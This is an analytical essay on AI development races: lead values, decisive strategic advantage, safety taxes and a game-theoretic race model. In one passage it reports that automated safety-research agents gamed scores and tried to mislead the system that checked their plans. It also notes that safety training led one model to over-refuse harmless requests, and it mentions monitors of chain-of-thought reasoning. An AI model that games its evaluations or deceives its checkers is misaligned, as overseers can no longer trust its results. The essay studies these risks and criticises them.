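A ban or pause is hard to keep if each developer expects to gain a lot by finishing first. In most industries, the company that reaches the market first earns extra profits until its rivals catch up. Self-amplification could make being first worth far more, because a developer whose AI speeds up its research might keep extending its lead.

### What a lead in time is worth

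Suppose that two developers follow the same path, one of them three months behind the other, and that capability doubles every four months. The leader is then always

2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68

times as capable as the follower, however long they both continue.

Now suppose capability grows in proportion to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date and *T* is a fixed date in the future. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinite capability at *T*. When the leader is 12 months from *T*, the follower is 15 months from it, so the leader is 15/12, or 1.25, times as capable. When the leader is one month away, the follower is four months away, and the leader is four times as capable. The follower is still three months behind, but far more progress now happens in three months.

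Limits such as the number of chips or the time it takes to train a model would stop the curve before *T*. If both developers face the same limit, the follower reaches it three months after the leader and the ratio falls back to 1. The leader would therefore have a large advantage only briefly, unless it used that time to gain something lasting, such as more chips or a way to hold the follower back.

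The return to research, *r*, determines whether the ratio grows or shrinks. The table assumes that the leader has a 60-day head start and, as before, that AI does all the research and the first doubling takes 30 days.

| Leader's doublings so far | Ratio if *r* = 1.2 | Ratio if *r* = 1 | Ratio if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 24 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 20 | about 1,100 | 4 | 1.05 |

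The same two-month lead could make the leader a thousand times as capable as the follower or leave them almost level. Nobody knows which column will describe AI. However, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, which looks most like the middle column.

### When a lead becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the largest possible prize a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. This is a demanding standard. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. For example, the United States and Russia could each destroy the other without being able to rule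 it.

For an AI developer, or the state behind it, to turn a lead into a decisive advantage, several conditions would have to hold:

- The lead is large at the moment when it matters, because growth is accelerating or rivals are years behind.
- The leader can turn its AI's abilities into power over others, for example through weapons, money or control of their computers. An AI system may design a weapon in a day, but somebody still has to find the materials and build it.
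- Rivals can't copy or steal the system in time.
- Whatever the leader builds can overcome existing defences, including nuclear missiles hidden in submarines.
- Rivals don't notice, or can't act together to stop it.
- The leader controls its own AI and is willing to use it against others.

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale observes that much thinking about AI policy takes a decisive strategic advantage for granted, and proposes to examine the concrete routes to it one at a time.

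The closest historical case is the period after 1945 when only the United States had atomic bombs. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third doubted that any government would accept a 50% chance of destruction for a 50% chance of ruling the world. KatjaGrace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found it much harder to dominate the rest.

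By a rough calculation in the same discussion, a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, noted that even this would give it only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. The required gain shrinks as developers grow. A company spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same output.

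Another participant objected that a project would not need to out-produce the world if it could dominate a small but crucial part of the economy, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others made. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it seize theirs. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast gain in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a gain, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

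### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in blog posts whether one small team could outpace the rest of the world. The posts appeared as a book in 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" means very rapid self-improvement).

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which develops tools that help improve one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

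Engelbart had understood the key ideas years before almost anyone else. Hanson concluded that good tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually build up among a large community of toolmakers and users. If AI is similar, one team will find only a small share of the insights it needs, however brilliant its founders are. Hanson also argued that the best competitor tends to get far ahead of the others when success depends on a few crucial design choices, and that the gap tends to be narrow when information leaks or firms need one another's products. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

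Yudkowsky agreed with the list, but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this helped to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A mouse made Engelbart's engineers a little faster but did not improve their brains, whereas an AI that designed a better AI would improve the researcher itself. The thousands of small insights would still be necessary, but an AI team might no longer need a large community to find them. If Eth and Davidson's estimate is right, it could run hundreds of thousands of copies of its best model instead. Hanson did not see why AI systems should build on their own successes any more than human teams with good tools do.

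So far, AI has developed much as Hanson expected, through many improvements by competing companies. But Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and Engelbart's tools never did anything comparable for his team. We don't yet know whether a developer's own AI could contribute more to the developer's progress than everyone outside the company does. KatjaGrace pointed out that as long as most of a system's improvement comes from the outside world, the outside world is probably improving about as fast.

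### How long recent leads have lasted

Epoch AI counted 17 models that held first place on its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Before them, OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no later model led for more than 98 days.

These figures make the race look closer than it was, because they count models instead of companies. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI held first place from mid-April to mid-November 2025 with four successive models, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed them. The count also treats any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

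Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was six months on a stricter test that required the open model's estimated score to exceed that of the closed model it was catching up with. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

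The table shows what leads of these lengths would be worth on the two growth curves described above.

| Lead | Ratio with doubling every 4 months | Ratio 12 months from *T* | Ratio 1 month from *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median model's time in first place) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 months (closed over open models) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 7 months (American over Chinese models) | 3.4 | 1.6 | 8 |

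None of these ratios looks large enough to let the leader dominate the world. A lead could matter more if AI sped up technology in general. If the world made a century's progress in a decade, a seven-month lead would equal about six years of progress at the old rate. That would help an army, but probably not enough to let it disarm a nuclear power. At a hundred times the old rate, the same lead would equal nearly 60 years of progress, roughly the gap between the biplanes of the First World War and the jets and guided missiles of the 1970s.

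### Copying, theft and publication

Followers stay close partly by learning from the leader. They read its papers, hire its staff and study its products, and some train their own models on a leading model's answers. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo summarizes a common argument that trade and theft would spread AI technology among many projects, and that weaker projects would form coalitions against the front-runner. He did not think this ruled out a decisive advantage.

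Theft could close a gap faster than imitation, because a rival that stole the leader's latest model would gain its abilities at once, provided the rival had the chips to run it. A rival that did this every month would never be more than a month behind, and the ratio one month before *T* would be 2 instead of 4. But a rival with far fewer chips would still fall behind between thefts, since it could run fewer automated researchers.

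The leader can also share less. A company that expects AI to transform its own research may, like UberTool, prefer to keep its best system for internal use. Yudkowsky predicted that competitors would share less information if they saw themselves as racing to reach a "Holy Grail" first. Epoch AI notes that leading companies already hold back some of their most capable models, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. The real gap may therefore be larger than four months. But a company that stops selling its best model loses the revenue that pays for chips.

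The short leads of 2024 to 2026 are therefore good evidence about an industry that sells its products and is still largely run by people, but weaker evidence about what would happen if one company's AI could do nearly all of its research.

### What the winner might lose

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country racing for superintelligence runs three risks: a rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI.

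War becomes more likely when each side misjudges the other's strength. Governments can count missiles, but they can't reliably measure a rival's AI, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. A government might also attack if it feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen, since leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

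The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, building it first would bring a much smaller military advantage than those racing to do so suppose. But a country that wrongly believed its nuclear forces were vulnerable might still be quick to launch them in a crisis.

The risk of losing control undermines the case for racing more directly, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for safety research, draw money and people away from it, and make countries more secretive and less willing to cooperate.

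Aschenbrenner, the co-author of *Existential Risk and Growth*, has argued for the opposite conclusion. He thinks the United States should compete fiercely because a comfortable lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and spend extra time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes both that China would not attack first and that the American government would want to use its lead this way. Recent data also suggest that a developer's lead may be too short. A developer seven weeks ahead can pause for only about seven weeks before someone passes it, while Bostrom expects useful safety work on a new system to continue for more than a year. The seven-month American lead over China would allow a longer pause, but only if every American company paused together.

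### Why belief in the prize is enough

Hanson observed that UberTool's potential gains were so large that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor. Suppose world domination would be worth $100 trillion to its holder and a serious attempt costs $10 billion. An investor who gives the attempt a one-in-a-thousand chance of success calculates an expected return of $100 billion, ten times the cost, despite being 99.9% sure it will fail. An investor who believes in the prize would spend the money even if the prize did not exist.

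A rival that didn't at first believe in the prize may then join the race, because it sees the first side spending and can't tell whether that side has evidence the rival lacks. It may also fear being dominated, even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone. The rival's spending then looks to the first side like confirmation that the prize is real. If the prize isn't real, failure to reach it won't easily correct the mistake, because both sides can conclude that they haven't got there yet. Formal models of racing therefore need to include only what each team thinks it stands to gain or lose, and a mistaken belief can lead developers to cut corners on safety just as a correct one can.

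Many influential people in the United States do believe that being first to build advanced AI would bring a large advantage. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote a commission on relations with China, which in 2024 recommended to Congress a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

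They find much less evidence of this belief in China, whose government does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that the United States has consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. Much of the lobbying that describes a race comes from technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

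## What safety costs a developer

A race makes AI more dangerous only if making a system safe takes extra time or makes it work less well. Otherwise, even a developer desperate to finish first would have no reason to build an unsafe one. The pressure to cut corners therefore depends on how large these drawbacks are, as well as on how much a lead is worth.

### The predictions of 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky predicted that safety would add little work. He expected even a project rushing towards superintelligence to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly. A project that skipped the safety work could then save at most one eleventh of the total, or about 9%. He thought this would hardly matter next to differences in funding and the researchers' ability.

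Saving 9% of the work matters more when rivals are close together. If time is proportional to work, the saving on a two-year project is more than nine weeks, while the median leading model has recently held first place for only about seven weeks. Yudkowsky also counted effort separately from understanding. He accepted that Friendliness might require very deep understanding, and predicted only that a team with that understanding could apply it quickly.

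He expected even this prediction to fail if computing power became extremely plentiful, because trial and error could then replace insight. In directed evolution, for example, a program generates many variants of an AI, keeps those that score best on a test, and repeats. The programmers don't need to know why the surviving variants work. But even with faster computers, they would still have to work out what to test for and whether a system that passed would stay Friendly.

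Yudkowsky therefore thought that the skill needed to build AI would eventually fall well below the skill needed to make it Friendly. The search would run so fast that Friendliness took up most of the programmers' time, and a project that skipped it would finish first. Humanity might come through this with ten leading projects, he wrote, "but not a hundred". Suppose that each project independently has a 95% chance of taking Friendliness seriously. The chance that all of them do is

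0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% with ten projects, and

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% with a hundred.

Developers now build AI by a method between design and blind search. Engineers choose a model's structure and training data, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's billions of numbers in small steps to improve its score. Unlike evolution, which relies on random variation, the algorithm calculates which way to adjust each number. But nobody writes or fully understands the model's reasoning, so Yudkowsky was largely right that computing power could replace understanding. The many projects he feared have not appeared, because frontier models need so many chips that there are much closer to ten leading developers than a hundred.

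Yudkowsky was only partly right that computing power would do little for Friendliness. Developers train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests with the same kind of search that makes them more capable, so they can use computing power to improve behaviour as well as ability. However, a model that behaves well in tests may still not be Friendly in his sense, because Friendliness had to hold at every later level of ability.

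### Four kinds of cost

Making an AI system safe can require its developer to give up time, money or capability. Researchers often call this loss the alignment tax or the safety tax. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Christiano with popularizing the term. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With "No Tax", the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With "Max Tax", making the system safe destroys all of its performance.

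In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates lost performance, the expense of development and the delay before release. A developer can also pay by withholding something its customers want, which makes four kinds of cost:

- Lost capability: the safe version does worse at useful tasks.
- Delay: the developer spends extra weeks or months on training, testing and repairs.
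- Money and staff: the developer pays for researchers, human raters and chips.
- Features withheld: the system refuses some requests, or the developer sells it only to certain customers.

A safety method can put a developer at a disadvantage in one way but not in others. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* suggests that training AI systems to have human values would reduce their performance only slightly and add little expense, but could take a long time to get right.

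A developer can often choose whether safety takes more time or more money. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and that a safe system needs 16% more computing power than an unsafe one to perform equally well. The safe system's developer is then about seven weeks behind, since 3^(7/52) ≈ 1.16. A rich developer could avoid the delay by buying 16% more chips.

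A single delay also sets a developer back much less than a lasting slowdown does. A developer that pauses once for seven weeks stays seven weeks behind. If safety measures instead make every step of research take 10% longer, the developer is about two months behind after two years and four months behind after four, and the gap keeps growing.

### What safety training does to capability

An early measurement of lost performance comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own answers, and further training rewarded the model for answers like those they preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the model then did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. When OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the further training, the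 losses shrank on every test. The model then did better than GPT-3 on a test of common sense but still did worse in reading comprehension and translation.

Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. That is well below Yudkowsky's figure of a tenth, though it leaves out wages. The safety gain was also limited. InstructGPT was somewhat more truthful than GPT-3, but it was less toxic only when users asked it to be respectful, and it was no less biased.

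In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues found a much larger loss in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. They used an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Learning to reason had raised the model's share of harmful answers on test questions from 16.7% to 60.4%. They then trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Each refusal followed a short, fixed line of thought in one version and long reasoning in another.

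Training on short refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but it also lowered the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% it had scored before it learned to reason. Training on long refusals lowered the average by only seven points but left 30.8% of answers harmful. Either kind of training took no more than 15 minutes on eight chips, so the developer gave up little besides capability.

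The worst result is probably due to a crude method. A model trained on 1,000 examples of stopping after a brief thought may learn to stop early on mathematics problems too. The test of harm was also crude, since one question that Huang and colleagues treated as harmful only asked for a Spanish swear word.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to keep safety training from weakening a model's reasoning. They trained models on safety and reasoning together and checked at each step whether the change that made answers safer would make reasoning worse. If so, they removed the part of the change that harmed reasoning and kept the rest. When the two goals conflict strongly, this leaves little of the safety training, so they also chose the reasoning problems that conflicted with it least. Their mathematical guarantee that reasoning won't get worse is approximate and covers only the kinds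 of reasoning they trained on.

The table shows average scores out of 100. The tests differ between the two papers, so the "before" and "after" scores are best compared within each row. For Huang and colleagues, "safety" is the share of answers that were not harmful.

| Training | Parameters | Capability before | Capability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals, Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | 63.4 | 32.5 | 39.6 | 99.2 |
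| Long refusals, Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | 63.4 | 56.3 | 39.6 | 69.2 |
| Joint training, Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| Joint training, Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

Five rival methods left the 7-billion-parameter model with capability scores between 60.0 and 63.5. Sun and colleagues also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Their claim to have eliminated the safety tax is therefore slightly too strong, but this drop is far smaller than the 31-point drop caused by short refusals.

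The models' willingness to answer harmless requests suffered more than their capability. The original 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, many of which resembled harmful ones. Judging by its safety scores, the version in the table is one that refused 47.7%. Extra training on harmless requests reduced this to 22.3% but made the model slightly less safe. Customers would probably mind having ordinary questions refused more than a one-point drop in mathematics scores.

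*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss and notes that methods for reducing it still left a slight one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must suffer. Sun and colleagues' results support the later view if "usefulness" includes answering harmless questions.

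Safety training can require little money and few staff. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) reports strong safety results from only 1,000 examples. Leike, as summarized in *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, suggests that the cost of aligning a model may have little to do with its size. If so, that cost becomes a smaller share of the budget as models grow.

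Other precautions cost money every time a customer uses the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes a choice between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons for longer. The two can be about equally capable. The smaller one is easier to monitor because it writes out more of its reasoning, but it uses more computing power per answer. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax".

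None of these experiments measured the delay caused by testing a frontier model and fixing the problems found. That delay can be much longer than the training, and some companies accepted delays of weeks or more in 2026.

### When safety improves the product

Some safety work makes a model more useful, which offsets the expense of doing it. OpenAI's researchers found that training InstructGPT on human preferences made it more helpful to users than making the model 100 times larger would have.

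Yudkowsky had described a simpler example in 2001. A self-improving program could count its own improvements, and if it normally made 1,000 a day, it could stop and alert the programmers after making 50,000 in 24 hours. This might catch the start of an intelligence explosion, but it would be useful even without one, because programmers don't want a system to change beyond recognition overnight.

*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) reports that some safety methods also raised scores on hard reasoning tasks, and attributes this to the high-quality reasoning in the training examples. A developer could get the same benefit by training on good reasoning unrelated to safety, so the result does not show that safety itself made the models more capable.

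Even a careless developer would adopt safety measures that improve its product, so those measures don't settle whether a race is dangerous. Suppose one safety measure makes a product 5% better and another makes it 3% worse. A developer that adopts both ends up with a better product, but skipping the second would make it better still. Customers can also see at once whether a model follows instructions, but not whether it would fail in a rare emergency, so competition is likely to reward following instructions more than reliability in emergencies.

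### Automated safety research

AI could also make the costly measures cheaper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, flattery, unsupported claims, privacy violations and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

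Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. For all ten problems in the study, the agents' leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The human researchers were at a disadvantage, however. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it also benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison. The result is stronger evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply than that their ideas are better than people's.

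The search was cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the chips for training, while one researcher would cost $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether an existing model could help make its successor safe, which is closer to what a frontier developer needs. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The winning method used only about 2,400 examples, but Sonnet 5 had been aiming for a high score on that audit, so the result probably overstates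 how well the method works.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, while others imitated the test or tried to mislead the system that checked their plans. Chen and colleagues reported no methods that came from cheating, but they warn that agents trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

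Cheaper safety research narrows a careless developer's advantage only if the cost of capability research does not fall faster. Chen and colleagues worry that it will, because capability is easier to measure. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each of the 150 attempts took five days instead of half an hour, five agents would need 150 days to make them all. That is about three times as long as the median leading model has held first place.

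### The unknown cost of making superhuman systems safe

All of these experiments dealt with behaviour that people already know how to recognize. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of safety research lack clear tests and produce results that people find hard to check. Automated researchers could then make a convincing case for a system's safety that contains serious errors neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would have spent resources on safety without making the system safe, and would be more willing to release it because of the flawed case.

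Today's safety training may also be cheap because it changes relatively little. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the hypothesis that some training alters a model's refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. Studies of certain models fit this hypothesis but do not show that it holds for all models or all safety training. Refusing may be enough for a chatbot, but a superhuman system that planned around its safeguards would need deeper changes, and nobody knows how much those would cost. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that its work did not directly address problems unique to superhuman systems.

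Safety could take a few percent of a developer's training budget, or years of research on a theory that nobody has yet. A race might leave little time for this work. In his 2001 plan, Yudkowsky wanted an AI on the verge of rapid self-improvement to slow down while its programmers caught up, but he thought the slowdown had to be shorter when rivals were close behind, so that a project that ignored Friendliness could not overtake it. The time available for safety would then depend on the developer's lead, even if the work needed more.

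## A model of developers who can trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a small mathematical model to work out how much time a developer will choose to spend on safety when its lead limits the time available. They designed the model for AI but noted that it fits any technology race in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Self-amplification does not appear in the equations and matters only because it could make second place worth much less than first.

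### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

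A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If complete safety would delay a team by ten weeks, then a μ of 1.5 means that the strongest possible team would finish 15 weeks before the weakest if both took the same precautions. In 2001, Yudkowsky predicted that skipping safety would matter little next to differences in funding and ability, which amounts to a claim that μ is large.

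### Nash equilibrium

To predict what the teams will do, Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own, even if the result is bad for everyone.

Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1.5, enmity is 1 and neither team knows who is more capable. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 56%, and its expected payoff rises slightly to 0.9 × 0.564, or about 0.51.

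The other team then has a reason to lower its safety too. The best reply to a completely safe rival is a safety level of about 0.90, the best reply to 0.90 is about 0.84, and the best reply to 0.84 is about 0.81. The replies keep falling until both teams reach 0.75, where neither can gain by changing its level alone. Each then expects a payoff of 0.375, less than if both had stayed completely safe.

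### When nobody knows who is ahead

At equilibrium, what a team gains by cutting safety a little balances what it loses. Suppose every team has chosen the same *s*, and one team lowers its own by a tiny amount ε.

The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ. This increase is the same for any number of teams, because a larger field gives the team more rivals to overtake but makes overtaking any one of them less likely to put it in first place. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and a rival's victory is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε × *se*/μ.

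The team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Its expected loss is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, a μ of 1.5 and an enmity of 1, the formula gives 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%.

Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption that a team does not know its own capability by arguing that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position. The researchers knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. The assumption fits less well in 2026, when companies can compare their models on public tests, although the hardest remaining steps may still be uncertain.

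### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its capability, *x*, can adjust its safety to its chance of winning. With two teams, a team with capability *x* has probability *x*/μ of being the stronger one, so *x*/μ replaces 1/*n* in the expected loss.

The expected gain changes too. More capable teams take more precautions, which brings their scores closer to those of weaker teams. If safety rises by *k* for each extra point of capability, a rival one point more capable scores only 1 − *k* points higher. Cutting safety by ε then raises the chance of winning by ε/(μ(1 − *k*)). Balancing gain and loss gives

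*se*/(μ(1 − *k*)) = *x*/μ.

Since *s* = *kx*, this reduces to *ke* = 1 − *k*, so *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). For any number of teams, the result is

*s* = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. In the example, each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable of two teams has an average capability of 1.0, so the winner's average safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

### When everyone's capability is public

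If the teams know one another's capabilities, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best two. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its safety to slightly below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It is indifferent when

*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, so *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With an enmity of 1, the leader uses its entire lead for safety. If complete safety took a year and the leader was seven weeks ahead, its safety would be 7/52, or about 0.13, leaving an 87% chance of disaster. The model counts every week of safety work as equally useful, so this example is too pessimistic if the first few weeks achieve the most, as Bostrom expects.

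With two teams and a μ of 1.5, the average gap is 0.5, which suggests a risk of about 50%. The actual risk is slightly higher, about 52%, because a leader one point ahead is already completely safe, and a larger lead doesn't reduce the risk further.

The table gives the risk of disaster under several assumptions, all with a μ of 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
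|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In every case the most capable team wins, just as it would if all the teams were completely safe, so cutting corners only makes the winner's AI more dangerous.

### Why knowledge raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues' least expected result, which they called "the curse of too much information," is that the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

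A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. In the two-team example, a team with a capability of 0.3 has only a 20% chance of winning, so its recklessness would usually do no harm, and it chooses a safety level of 0.15. Learning that it is strong doesn't make a team more careful. Even the strongest possible team chooses 0.75, the same as when it knew nothing. Its strong rivals also give up part of their advantage for safety, which squeezes the scores into half the range. By cutting a little safety, the team can therefore overtake twice as many possible rivals, and this cancels its reason to be more careful.

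Knowing a rival's capability can make a leader safer or much more reckless. The next table applies the three rules to particular pairs of teams, with an enmity of 1.

| Capabilities | Risk if nobody knows | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.1 | 25% | 40% | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 25% | 85% | 90% |

The risk is highest when both teams are weak if each knows only its own capability, and when the teams are close in capability if everyone knows both. The difference matters most when μ is large, because it is then very unlikely that both teams are weak but less unlikely that they are close. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 10, the risk is zero if neither team's capability is known, about 1.3% if each team knows only its own, and nearly 10% if everyone knows both.

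The result does not imply that developers should keep their safety research secret, because "information" in the model means only knowledge of who is ahead. Teams in the model cannot learn safety methods from one another. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can undermine the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

### What lower enmity changes

Lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know, because each has less to gain by beating a rival. It reduces the risk more when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level when capabilities are public, from Δ to 2Δ. When each team knows only its own capability, the same change raises safety by a third, from *x*/2 to *x*/1.5. In the two-team example, public knowledge is therefore safer than private knowledge when enmity is below about 0.85.

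Lowering enmity reduces risk less under private knowledge because corner-cutting spreads from weaker teams to stronger ones. The weakest possible teams can hardly win without cutting corners, slightly stronger teams cut corners to stay ahead of them, and so on up the scale. Even as enmity approaches zero, the risk in the example falls only to about 15%. Under public knowledge it falls to zero, because a second team that hardly minds losing has no reason to threaten the leader.

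This reversal depends on μ as well as enmity. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge only while μ is below about 1.67. Above that, the chance that both teams are weak is so small that private knowledge is safer again.

### When more teams help

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each of five teams has only a 20% chance of being the one whose safety matters, so it gives up safety more readily than it would with one rival. If capabilities are public, the leader's nearest rival tends to be closer behind when there are more teams. When μ is 1.5, the average gap between the two most capable teams falls from 0.5 with two teams to 0.25 with five.

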